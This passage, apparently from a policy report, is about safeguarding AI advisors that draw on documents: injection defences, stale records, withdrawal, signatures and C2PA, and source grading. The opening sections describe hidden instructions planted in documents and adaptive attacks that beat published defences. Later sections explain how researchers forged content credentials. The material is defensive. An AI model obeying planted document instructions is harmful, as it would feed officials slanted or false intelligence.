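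Some of these instructions are in the file but invisible to people. Software can catch many of them at admission by taking a picture of each page, reading the words from the picture and comparing them with the text in the file. If the file contains words that aren't visible on the page, the document should go to the holding store. This check won't catch a visible instruction, such as one in a footnote on page 47.

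Many defences exist for the model itself, but they tend to do much worse once attackers adapt to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 evaluation in which adapted attacks beat all eight published defences tested, with success rates above 50%. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate against existing defences on one small model rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adapted ones. Some of that rise may come from the choice of cases, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adapted ones covered a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

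Simply telling the model to ignore instructions in documents works badly. *MINE* (2026) describes tests in which a model with 70 billion weights answered questions from documents, much as an advisor does. Two defences that rely on warnings to the model let through 61% and 80% of attacks in short documents and more than 97% in long ones. The researchers' own defence, which removes the suspicious passage and keeps the rest of the document, let through only 4.76% in short documents and 23.2% in long ones, even though the attacker knew how it worked and designed the attack to get past it.

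A low success rate for attackers can also be misleading. Two other defences in the same tests blocked most attacks by discarding the document, and the model then answered fewer than 10% of the short-document questions correctly. With the researchers' own defence, it answered 85% correctly.

Results also vary from model to model. *CounterSteer* (2026) compares defences for models that use tools to carry out tasks. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, adapted attacks succeeded 67% of the time with no defence, 53% with one widely used filter and 14% to 18% with the best four defences. PIGuard, a filter among those four, let through 17% of attacks on that model but 36% on a Qwen model. The researchers' own method, which adjusts the model's internal calculations, lowered the success rate on a Llama model only from 38% to 31%. This variation is another reason to repeat tests after a change of supplier.

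Rules enforced outside the model have held up better. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on Progent, software that restricts which tools a model may use and how. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but the researchers wrote it by hand, so a more persistent attacker might get further. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter on the model's output let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. Those attacks came from users trying to extract confidential text, not from documents.

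Such rules can stop an advisor from sending an email or revealing a password, but they can't detect slant in a paragraph about troop numbers. An agency should assume that some hidden instructions will work and limit their effects. For example, an advisor that reads outside documents should not be able to add documents to its own collection. None of these defences stops an ordinary false statement, like those that Guerra and colleagues planted.

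### Expiry dates and the strike on Minab

A genuine, unaltered document can still mislead because it is old. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to the preliminary inquiry described in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

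Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, relays Bloomberg's account of how the error went uncorrected. Walls and separate entrances appear to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw them. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform, recommended the site as a target for the first day.

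The cause is still in dispute. Officials told Bloomberg that the failures were over-reliance on Maven, bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports former military officials' view that human analysts missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). None of these accounts suggests that an enemy tampered with the record.

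An expiry date makes a record lapse unless someone renews it. If the Minab listing had needed renewal every two years, analysts would have had to review it about four times between 2017 and the strike. The right interval depends on the subject. The text of a treaty may never need to expire, but a list of deputy ministers might need checking every three months. The advisor can still use an expired document to answer questions about the past, as long as it shows the document's date, but not as evidence of the current situation.

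These reviews would take fairly little staff time. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month. If each target had one record and each record took 30 minutes to review, a yearly check would take 6,500 hours, the work of about four full-time staff. But agencies do not always protect this kind of work from cuts. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and Torpey reports that no member of such a team reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

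Hurried staff can also renew a record without looking at it, so the log should show what evidence they checked. Staff need to attach corrections to the record itself, in every system that holds a copy. The analyst's 2019 remarks might have been enough to remove the school from the target list if the planners' software had displayed them. Palantir has since added features that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, which have reportedly caught some anomalies.

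### Withdrawing a document and the answers that used it

On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered 19 intelligence products to be retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade. Michael Ellis, the deputy director, led an internal review that also found the products fell short of the agency's standards. The CIA published redacted versions of three, the oldest from January 2015.

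The announcement is about the reports and does not mention search indexes or AI systems. But taking a report off an internal website does not take it out of a retrieval system, which holds its own copies of the passages and the lists of numbers computed from them. Unless someone removes those too, an advisor could go on quoting a retracted report as the agency's current view. Withdrawal therefore takes several steps:

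1. Block the document's identifier, so that the advisor stops retrieving it at once.
2. Delete its passages from the index, along with any stored summaries and answers based on them, and send the same order to every other network that holds a copy.
3. Search for several distinctive sentences from the document to confirm that nothing comes back.
4. Find every past answer for which the model received a passage from the document.
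5. Run those questions again without it, and tell the people who received the original answers what has changed.

The fourth step is possible only if the software has recorded which passages the model received for each answer. Suppose staff withdraw the shipyard report in June as a forgery. They see from the log that the advisor has given 2,000 answers since March and that the model received passages from the report for 60 of them. Only 14 of the 60 cite the report, but staff should check all 60, because a model can use a passage without citing it. They rerun each question several times, since a model's wording varies, compare the conclusions with the original ones, and find that 12 have changed.

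The error may also have spread further. Perhaps officials copied two of the twelve answers into written assessments, and someone added those assessments to the collection, where the advisor used them for 25 more answers. Staff would then have a total of 85 answers to check. They can trace how the error spread only if the record for each assessment lists the answers and documents it was based on.

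Withdrawal can also be a political act. The three reports that the CIA published were about white women in violent extremism, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. The announcement says the 19 products were not independent of political considerations, but it doesn't identify a false statement in any of them. Officials who disagree could make the same complaint about the withdrawal, because it began with a board of presidential appointees, and an outsider can't tell from the announcement who is right.

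An agency can at least make its system record why staff withdrew each document. The system should use a forgery only to answer questions about forgeries. If staff withdrew a document over its tone or choice of subject, they could keep it available to analysts who ask for it, labeled with who withdrew it and why. The agency should also keep a sealed copy of everything it withdraws, so that a later director can reverse the decision and a historian can examine it.

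### After a break-in

In November 2026 the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, discovered a breach of a shared unclassified system. The system held an analysis tool that searches open-source and other unclassified material, and the network helps both agencies draw intelligence from public and commercial data, according to Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026). The breach exposed some unclassified information. A CIA official said that the agency had resolved the disruption and that it had not affected classified systems. Officials have not reported any tampering with documents.

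An agency in this position should check its documents even without such a report. Staff can recompute the hash of every document and compare it with the list on the separate system. If 39,997 of 40,000 match, they restore the other three from a backup and review every answer that used them since the last clean check. A file that an intruder added will have no entry on the list. The passages in the index need their own hashes, because an intruder could alter the passages without changing the original files.

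The main damage from such a breach may be to confidentiality. Ben Bernstein, an adviser at the security company Huntress, said that an adversary who can see what analysts search for learns about American intelligence priorities and blind spots (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). The log that makes withdrawal possible holds this information, since it lists every question and the passages the advisor used to answer it. The agency should therefore encrypt the log, keep it separate from the internet-facing system, and delete entries once nobody is likely to rely on the answers.

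## What digital signatures and content credentials prove

Comparing hashes can reveal that somebody altered a file inside the agency's system, but not that somebody altered it earlier, because the agency computed its first hash from whatever arrived. A digital signature can reveal changes made on the way from the publisher. The publisher computes the hash before sending the file and signs it with a secret number, and the agency can then check that the file it received is the one the publisher signed.

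### How a signature works

A signer has two related numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone can use the public key, which the signer shares openly, to check a signature but not to produce one.

A example with small numbers shows how this works in RSA, a widely used scheme. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash, shortened for the example, is 4. The signer multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the recipient multiplies three 16s together to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone changes the file on the way so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the recipient can tell that the file no longer matches the signature.

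A forger would need the private key, 7. Anyone who can split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11, can work it out in a few seconds. Real RSA keys use a number with more than 600 digits, which no published method can factor in a useful amount of time. Other schemes rely on different problems, but each depends on some calculation remaining impractical.

The recipient also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate authority checks who holds a key and then signs a certificate linking the key to its holder. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm they have reached the right website.

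### The parts of a content credential

A content credential is a signed record, attached to a media file, of where the file came from and how people have edited it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard, and its guide describes three parts of a credential (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, such as when a camera took a picture. The claim connects the assertions to the signer. The claim signature covers the whole record, so changing any statement breaks the signature. Every credential must include an assertion about what the signer did to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and another that ties the record to the file, usually with a hash.

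Suppose a freelance photographer near the border photographs 14 army trucks at 06:40 on 3 March. The camera records the time and coordinates as assertions. It hashes the image, leaving out the part of the file that will hold the credential, because a hash cannot cover a record that contains it. The camera then signs the claim with a private key stored in a protected chip and contacts a time-stamp authority, an outside server that signs the hash together with the current time, 06:42.

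When the photographer sends the file to an embassy, software there can check the credential in five steps:

1. Compute the hash of the image again and compare it with the one in the credential.
2. Check the signature on the claim with the public key in the certificate.
3. Trace the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.
4. Check the time-stamp authority's signature, using a second trust list for such authorities.
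5. Find out whether the issuer has revoked the certificate, which means cancelling it before it expires.

Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets C2PA's published requirements can join the first trust list. The requirements cover how carefully an authority issues certificates, but not whether the recipients are truthful.

The certificate usually belongs to the maker of the camera or software, according to the draft specification *Identity Assertion* (2024). The draft describes an extra signed statement that a named person can add. Without that statement, the embassy learns which make of camera signed the picture but not who took it.

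Suppose a newspaper buys the photograph, crops it to show six trucks and adds the caption "Invasion force heads for the border". Cropping changes the file, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard creates a new credential that records the crop and lists the original picture as a "parent", then signs it with its own key. If the embassy has only the newspaper's version, it can still check the camera's signature on the original record, but it cannot check the original hash without the original picture. Staff should ask the newspaper for the original file, which would also show the other eight trucks.

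### What the convoy photograph proves

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed particular bytes and that nobody has changed those bytes since. An analyst needs other evidence to answer most questions about the convoy.

| Question | What a valid camera credential establishes |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the picture since the camera signed it? | No, as far as the hash covers the file |
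| Who signed it? | A device with a key that the camera's maker certified; not a named photographer |
| When did the camera take it? | No later than 06:42 on 3 March; the 06:40 is the camera's own statement |
| Where? | Only what the camera recorded, which a false satellite-navigation signal could change |
| Are the trucks real, and are there soldiers in them? | Nothing |
| Is this an invasion force? | Nothing; if the newspaper signed the caption, only that the newspaper wrote it |
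| Is the signer honest? | Nothing |

Propagandists often present old pictures as new, and a time-stamp can't rule this out because it shows only that a picture existed by a certain date. If someone this morning signs a photograph of a 2024 exercise, the time-stamp will be valid and will show this morning's date.

According to C2PA's guide, credentials show whether provenance information is intact, correctly formed and signed by someone with a certificate from the trust list, but not whether it is "true". When Google added credentials to its Messages app, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) also warned readers that the feature would not tell them whether a picture was real or fake.

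### Cameras that signed false pictures

Even the narrow guarantee depends on cameras signing only what their sensors capture. Nikon added C2PA credentials to its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack had made the camera sign a picture that included material from a camera without credentials, and that the result passed authentication checks. He did this without stealing a signing key.

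Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. It then stopped issuing certificates and said it would revoke all existing ones, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. Honest photographers' pictures therefore lost their valid status along with the fakes.

Revocation did not solve the problem straight away. Cameras that had not reconnected to Nikon's cloud service kept signing photographs, and online checking tools kept accepting them because the standard procedure did not check whether Nikon had revoked a certificate. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* points out that Nikon could do nothing about other organisations' tools. An agency can reject these signatures by running its own checking software with the revocation check switched on. It should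 also recheck stored files after each revocation. If 12 of the 300 signed photographs in a collection came from the affected cameras, staff should treat those 12 as unsigned, not as fakes.

The Nikon service was still in beta, but researchers have also defeated a more mature system. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan published an AI-generated image with a valid credential describing it as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines. Buchanan explains in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) that the phone's security chip kept the private key secret, but an attacker who controls the rest of the phone can use the chip to sign anything. YouTube labelled a video that Buchanan had signed as captured with a camera, then apparently removed the label after the demonstration became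 public.

Buchanan notes that governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile ways of taking over phones. The demonstration is therefore more worrying for an intelligence agency than for someone checking personal photos, because the forger the agency fears most is also the one best able to repeat it.

A second demonstration, in Buchanan's *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026), undermined the time-stamp. Buchanan photographed a lottery ticket a few hours before a draw, signed the picture and obtained a genuine time-stamp, then edited the winning numbers into the picture after the draw. Every signature remained valid because Buchanan had excluded the entire file from the hash. The standard lets a signer exclude parts of a file for technical reasons, such as leaving room for the credential. None of the checking tools Buchanan could find reported anything unusual. The proposed remedy is a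 fixed list, for each file format, of the parts a signer may exclude. Even without a change to the standard, an agency's own software can reject any file whose hash leaves out part of the picture.

Apple tried to make such attacks harder with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that signs the data at the sensor. Apple's servers then develop the picture and add Apple's signature. But according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers who discussed the design pointed out that a user can still photograph a screen. If a forger displays an AI-generated convoy on a large, sharp monitor and photographs it, the phone will correctly certify what its sensor recorded. Reflections or a pattern of fine lines may reveal the monitor, but an analyst has to look for them in the picture because the signature will be valid.

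*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a technical study of the C2PA standard, concludes that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism, legal evidence or other high-stakes uses. That seems right for any decision that rests on a credential alone. A credential can still save an analyst time, because it gives a maker, a date and an edit history to check against other evidence.

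### Stolen keys and hostile signers

A thief who obtains a newspaper's private key can publish a false convoy photograph in the newspaper's name. So can an impostor who persuades a certificate authority to issue a certificate in that name. In both cases the remedy is to revoke the certificate. C2PA allows an issuer to revoke only the signatures made after a certain time, so if the thief took the key on 10 May, pictures with a trusted time-stamp from April can stay valid. This works only if somebody can establish when the theft happened, which a competent intelligence service would try to hide.

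A hostile state may not need to steal or forge anything to mislead an AI advisor. Its defence ministry can buy an ordinary camera, drive 14 empty trucks to the border and publish a signed photograph of them. The credential would be valid and the information the camera signed would be true, but the photograph would give the false impression that an attack was coming.

The ministry's signature is still useful when an official asks what the neighbouring government has said. A signature on a communiqué shows that it came from the holder of the ministry's key, so a forger cannot insert "ten brigades" unnoticed. PDF files have supported signatures based on the same kind of certificate since 2000, and version 2.3 of the C2PA standard extends credentials to plain text documents. The agency should get the ministry's public key through a channel it already trusts, such as its own embassy, and record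 the signature as proof of authorship, leaving the signer's truthfulness to source grading.

### Missing credentials and watermarks

Most of what an intelligence agency collects has no signature. Many cameras cannot sign photographs, and screenshots have no credentials. A photograph that has a credential may lose it. When a social media platform shrinks or compresses a photograph, it creates a new file that no longer matches the original hash, and its software may discard the attached credential.

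Platforms change their software often, so the agency should test the ones it collects from. Every few months, staff could post ten harmless signed photographs to each platform, download them from another account and check which credentials remain. Analysts can infer nothing from a missing credential on a platform that removes all ten. If a platform keeps all ten, they have slightly more reason to ask why a picture supposedly from a signing camera arrived without one.

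A missing credential is usually weak evidence that a picture is fake. Suppose an analyst thinks a convoy photograph is as likely to be fake as genuine, and that 2% of genuine pictures from the region carry a valid credential, compared with 0.5% of fakes. A valid credential then raises the chance that the picture is genuine from 50% to 80%, but a missing one lowers it only to 49.6%. A valid credential also becomes weaker evidence as forgers sign more of their fakes. If they sign 2% of them, it no longer changes the odds.

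An adversary can also exploit people's trust in credentials to make a genuine photograph look fake. Someone could use an AI tool to change a patch of sky in a real photograph of the convoy, then publish the result. The new credential would accurately record that AI had edited the picture, and readers might dismiss the trucks as invented.

*Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, discusses a way to recover lost credentials. Durable Content Credentials add a watermark and a fingerprint to the signed record. The watermark is a faint pattern in the picture that software can detect but people normally cannot see. The fingerprint is a short description of how the picture looks, which a service stores in a database to match copies later. If a platform strips the record from the convoy photograph, an analyst can use either one to find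 the original credential.

The hash in the recovered credential won't match the compressed copy, because it was computed from the original file. A person still has to compare the two pictures, since a forger could have added four trucks to the copy and left it similar enough to the original to recover the same credential.

Watermarks and signatures fail in different ways. A watermark can survive compression that destroys a signed record, but detecting it is statistical and can produce errors. It usually carries little information, and an attacker may be able to remove it or copy it onto another picture. A signature check either passes or fails, and changing a single byte can make it fail. Many watermarks only mark content as AI output, which is often less informative than it looks. Masnick, writing in Techdirt in August 2026, objected that a label showing only that someone used AI puts people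 writing in a second language in the same category as deceivers. An embassy cable translated with AI could carry such a mark and be entirely accurate.

### How signing can expose a source

The information that helps an analyst verify a photograph may also help a hostile security service find the person who took it. The human rights group WITNESS describes a documentary filmmaker who wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Masnick relates that the filmmaker's editing software, which supports C2PA, asked for a name, an email address and a country during installation. The WITNESS report presents this as a way provenance software could reveal a source who never used AI.

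An informant in a shipyard faces the same danger even without entering a name. If the informant's phone signs a picture of a submarine and a holiday picture with the same certificate, anyone who has both files can link the two pictures. Apple's design tries to keep users anonymous, but critics noted that this protection depends on Apple's cloud, according to InfoQ.

Checking a credential can also leak information. Uploading the submarine picture to a public checking website gives its operator a copy. If the agency's software queries a certificate authority to see whether a certificate is still valid, the authority may learn that somebody is interested in that device. Staff should check credentials on the agency's own network and download revocation lists in bulk, so that no single request helps identify the informant.

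The agency can keep the signed original in a restricted store and circulate a copy without the credential. An officer who has checked the original then signs the copy with the agency's key and adds a short statement such as "credential valid on 3 March; source details withheld". Readers have to trust the officer's word, as they would for any protected source.

The original credential may be worth keeping for pictures that a government plans to publish. Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that WITNESS and its partners began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. A government that accuses a neighbour of moving troops can expect people to dismiss its pictures too. If the photographer is safe and has agreed, the government can give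 allies the signed original to examine for themselves.

### Signing the government's own reports

Signatures are most useful on the government's own reporting because the government controls both signing and verification. It issues the keys, knows who holds each one and can cancel a lost key within minutes. It can also require everyone to sign, so a missing signature is a reason to check. It is normal for a stranger's photograph to be unsigned, but an unsigned cable from an attaché who has signed every one for three years warrants a call to the attaché.

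Suppose the defence attaché writes that two battalions have reached the border. The attaché signs the cable with a key on a smart card, and the signature covers the text, the date and the identifiers of any earlier reports the cable draws on. Software in the capital checks the signature before the cable enters the collection. If someone has altered the text on the way, the check fails and the cable goes to the holding store. If two later cables list the attaché's report as their only origin, the signed identifiers show that they repeat it.

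Checking signatures on embassy cables should produce a manageable number of false alarms. If 30 embassies send a total of 600 cables a week and 0.5% fail the check because of expired certificates or faulty clocks, staff have three cables to investigate. On the open web, however, rejecting unsigned material would leave the advisor with almost nothing to read, because hardly anything there is signed.

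The attaché signed the whole cable, so when a retrieval system gives the advisor only a passage from it, nobody can check the signature against that passage alone. Ordinary software outside the model has to find the signed cable, check its signature and confirm that the passage appears in it word for word. A language model cannot verify a signature by reading a document, and a forger can type "digitally verified" at the top of any page.

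C2PA's rules allow an organisation to add its own certificate authorities to the trust list, so a ministry could use the same tools for embassy photographs as for outside media. It should label the two differently in its system, because a certificate from the ministry identifies an employee whom the ministry can question, while one from a camera maker may identify only a device.

None of this protects against an attaché who believes an invented story, or against an insider with a valid card. For particularly sensitive reports, the agency can require a second officer to sign, so that one dishonest or careless person cannot introduce a false report. The second officer has to see the evidence, though. If they sign only because the first officer did, the report looks better supported than it is.

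### Signatures that must last for years

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and should also resist future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

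Three days earlier, NSA (2026) had told the owners of national security systems to speed up the same move. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Neither the companies nor these agencies named an algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several experts' guesses, but nobody with access to the findings has publicly confirmed one. An agency therefore doesn't know whether the signatures on its own records are affected.

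An adversary can collect encrypted messages today and read them once it can break the encryption. If it breaks a signature scheme, it can instead work out a private key from the public one and sign new documents that appear to be old. Suppose the attaché signs a cable in 2026 and an inquiry needs it in 2046. If someone breaks the scheme in 2035, a forger could produce a second validly signed cable dated 2026, and the inquiry could not tell from the signatures which one was genuine.

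A time-stamp helps only if nobody has broken the scheme the time-stamp authority used. The usual remedy is to add a new time-stamp, made with a stronger scheme, while the old one is still sound. The new time-stamp covers the document, its original signature and the old time-stamp, so it proves that all three existed before the break. C2PA supports such time-stamps as a "proof of existence", and its guide allows a signer to add one after signing if the certificate has not yet expired.

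An agency can quickly time-stamp even a large collection by putting the hashes of all its signed records into one list and time-stamping the list. For 40,000 records with 64-character hashes, the list would be about 2.6 million characters, roughly the length of four or five long novels. Staff should also keep a copy on a write-once disc, locked away and off the network, as evidence that does not depend on any signature scheme.

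Replacing the signing equipment will be harder. NSA warns that the signatures built into a device's basic software, and the chips that check them, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A ministry that orders 500 signing cameras in 2027 and expects to use them for eight years should therefore ask whether the maker can change the signature scheme later. The ministry may also not control when old signatures stop being accepted. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more 'aggressive' timeline on PQC migration*, reports that the US government has moved its deadline for the change from 2035 to 2030, and that NIST, the American standards institute, plans an even faster schedule for retiring older algorithms. Johnson also reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop accepting certain certificate authorities' keys on 15 March 2027.

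Soghoian warns that rushed upgrades can take important systems down. Renewing time-stamps carries little of that risk because it doesn't change the documents or the advisor's software. The agency can therefore renew them first, then replace the signing systems in stages.

The new schemes may also have weaknesses. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers but not yet in use. Dustin Moody, who leads NIST's post-quantum work, told Johnson that NIST had dropped at least one algorithm in every round of evaluation so far because of newly discovered flaws. The agency should therefore record which scheme protects each document, so that if one fails, staff can find the affected records and time-stamp them again the same day.

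## Grading sources and reports with the Admiralty code

A valid signature on the defence attaché's cable shows who wrote it, but a reader still has to decide whether to believe it. The decision depends on how often the attaché has been right before and how well the claim fits what the agency already knows. Intelligence agencies record these two judgements with the Admiralty code, using a letter for the source and a number for the report.

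The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War. *Intelligence source and information reliability* reports that Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited the code to his director, John Godfrey. NATO later adopted it. The code is now part of the alliance's joint intelligence doctrine, AJP-2.1, under the standardisation agreement STANAG 2511, according to pangearesearch's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*.

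### The two scales

The letter rates source reliability, or how far the agency can trust the source, judged mainly by its record and access. The number rates information credibility, or how likely this particular report is to be true, judged apart from its source. The wording below is the US Army's from the early 1970s, as given in Samet (1975), *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*.

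| Letter | The source | Number | The report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that staff cannot judge the source's reliability or the claim's accuracy. A source who has never reported before gets an F, and a claim that staff cannot compare with anything gets a 6. Software that ranked sources from A down to F would wrongly place a new source below one known to be unreliable, which gets an E.

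Under doctrine, officers should judge the source's reliability (the letter) and the report's credibility (the number) separately, so the source's record should not affect the number. If it did, a reader who treated the two ratings as separate evidence would count that record twice.

The number scale is also flawed, because a 1 describes how many sources agree while 2 to 5 describe how likely the claim is. Samet asks what an officer should do when a few sources confirm one another's highly improbable story. According to Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), a 5 under NATO's 2003 standard was for information that contradicts earlier reporting or clearly departs from a target's usual behaviour. The first true report of a surprise attack could easily fit that description. An agency should therefore make sure that somebody reads reports graded A5 or B5 and that no filter discards them.

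### Grading three reports

Suppose three reports about the neighbouring state reach the agency on 4 March.

| Report | What staff know about the source | What staff know about the claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A railway clerk says two battalions arrived by train on 2 March | 18 of the clerk's 20 earlier reports proved true | The army had booked the line that night, but nobody else has reported the arrival | B2 |
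| A smuggler says the army has closed the river bridge to civilians | The smuggler has sold the embassy several invented stories | Soldiers turned back an embassy driver at the bridge, and a satellite image shows a barrier | E1 |
| A defence ministry official says an attack will begin on 10 March | The official has been accurate for six years | The army has called up no reserves, moved no fuel and sent many officers on leave | A5 |

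The smuggler is telling the truth this time, and the ministry official is honestly repeating a false rumour. If staff had based each report's credibility number on its source's reliability letter, they would have graded the smuggler's report E5 and probably ignored a real sign of trouble. They would have graded the official's warning A1 or A2, and ministers might have put the army on alert needlessly.

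Staff do not know on 4 March that the warning is false. The 5 means only that the other evidence points against it, and a government planning a surprise would try to hide its preparations. When 10 March passes without incident, staff should record the outcome and reconsider the official's reliability grade. One mistake in six years might justify a B.

### How officers used the code in an exercise

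The US Army began testing the code in the 1960s because it was building a computerised command system that rejected any message without both grades. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) summarise the early results in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*. Researchers examined every message that two divisions filed during seven days of a field exercise. Officers left the grades out when they had no standard form and wrote on plain paper.

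Fewer than half of the reports had grades, according to Samet's account of the same study. Among those that did, 87% had a letter and number from the same row of the scale, such as A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone made up 74% of the graded reports.

The officers may still have graded carefully. Most of the reports came from the army's own troops and patrols, which may really have been usually reliable and probably right. But a reader learns very little from a grade that nearly every report shares. *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) suggests that graders may also choose B2 because it is a safe way to present a report as valuable without sounding overconfident or uncritical.

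A follow-up study gave better evidence of error because it had an answer key. Officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's answer about 15% of the time on the letter and 49% of the time on the number. The researchers also tried two flow charts that led officers to a grade through yes-or-no questions, one based on the field manual and the other on the teachers' suggestions. Neither made the officers faster or more accurate. Ringel and colleagues concluded that intelligence officers did not have time for the scheme, even with the steps laid out.

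An agency that builds an AI advisor could easily repeat the army's mistake by making both grades compulsory for every document. Staff in a hurry would then enter B2 by default. It is better to allow "not graded" as an entry and to count the grades each month. If 74% are B2, a supervisor can take 50 of those reports, have a second person grade them without seeing the first grades, and compare the two sets of grades.

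### What the grades mean as probabilities

Samet wanted to know how likely officers thought a report was to be true at each grade. The subjects were 37 army captains near the end of an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the code before. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, each captain read that a report had warned of an attack on their camp the next day. They saw either the letter or the number and estimated the chance that the attack would happen.

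| Letter alone | Average estimate | Number alone | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 1 | 93% |
| B | 73% | 2 | 79% |
| C | 57% | 3 | 61% |
| D | 36% | 4 | 38% |
| E | 18% | 5 | 21% |

The estimates behind these averages varied widely. For both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true", they ranged from 40% to 80%, so one officer could write a 3 to mean "probably not" and another could read it as "very likely". Even for "confirmed by other sources", the lowest estimate was 70%. Individual captains were fairly consistent from one session to the next, so most of the disagreement was between people.

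When the captains saw both grades, one step down the number scale lowered their estimates about as much as two steps down the letter scale. On average, they gave a report graded E1, like the smuggler's, a 75% chance of being true, and one graded A5, like the ministry official's, a 38% chance.

Most of them also ignored the manual's rule that the two grades are separate. Samet showed them one grade and asked how likely each value of the other was. Ten of the 37 treated the grades as unrelated, while the other 27 expected an A to come with a 1, a B with a 2, and so on. In a questionnaire at the end, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

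Kelly and colleagues ran a newer test with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Each person rated six of the code's letter and number combinations on scales from 0 to 100. The two groups gave similar answers, although 62% of the analysts had seen the code before and only 13% of the public had. Training therefore seems to have less effect on how people read the code than an agency might hope.

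The analysts' answers also depended on the question. They rated E1 as more likely to be accurate than A5, which agrees with Samet, but for less extreme pairs such as A3 and C1 they weighed the letter and number about equally. When Kelly and colleagues asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts gave the letter more weight in every pair. An analyst may therefore interpret the same grade differently depending on whether a minister asks if the information is trustworthy or if it is true.

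It is less clear whether people have particular trouble with grades whose letter and number conflict, such as A5. In an earlier study by Mandel and colleagues, 57 analysts gave less consistent answers for these grades when asked twice. But the study's scoring method favoured estimates near 0 or 100, where estimates for A1 and E5 tend to fall. Using a different method, Kelly and colleagues found the most consistent answers for partly mismatched grades such as A3, both in their own experiments and in the older data. Their method mildly penalises extreme estimates, so it may be biased in the opposite direction, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

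### Criticism, defence and replacements

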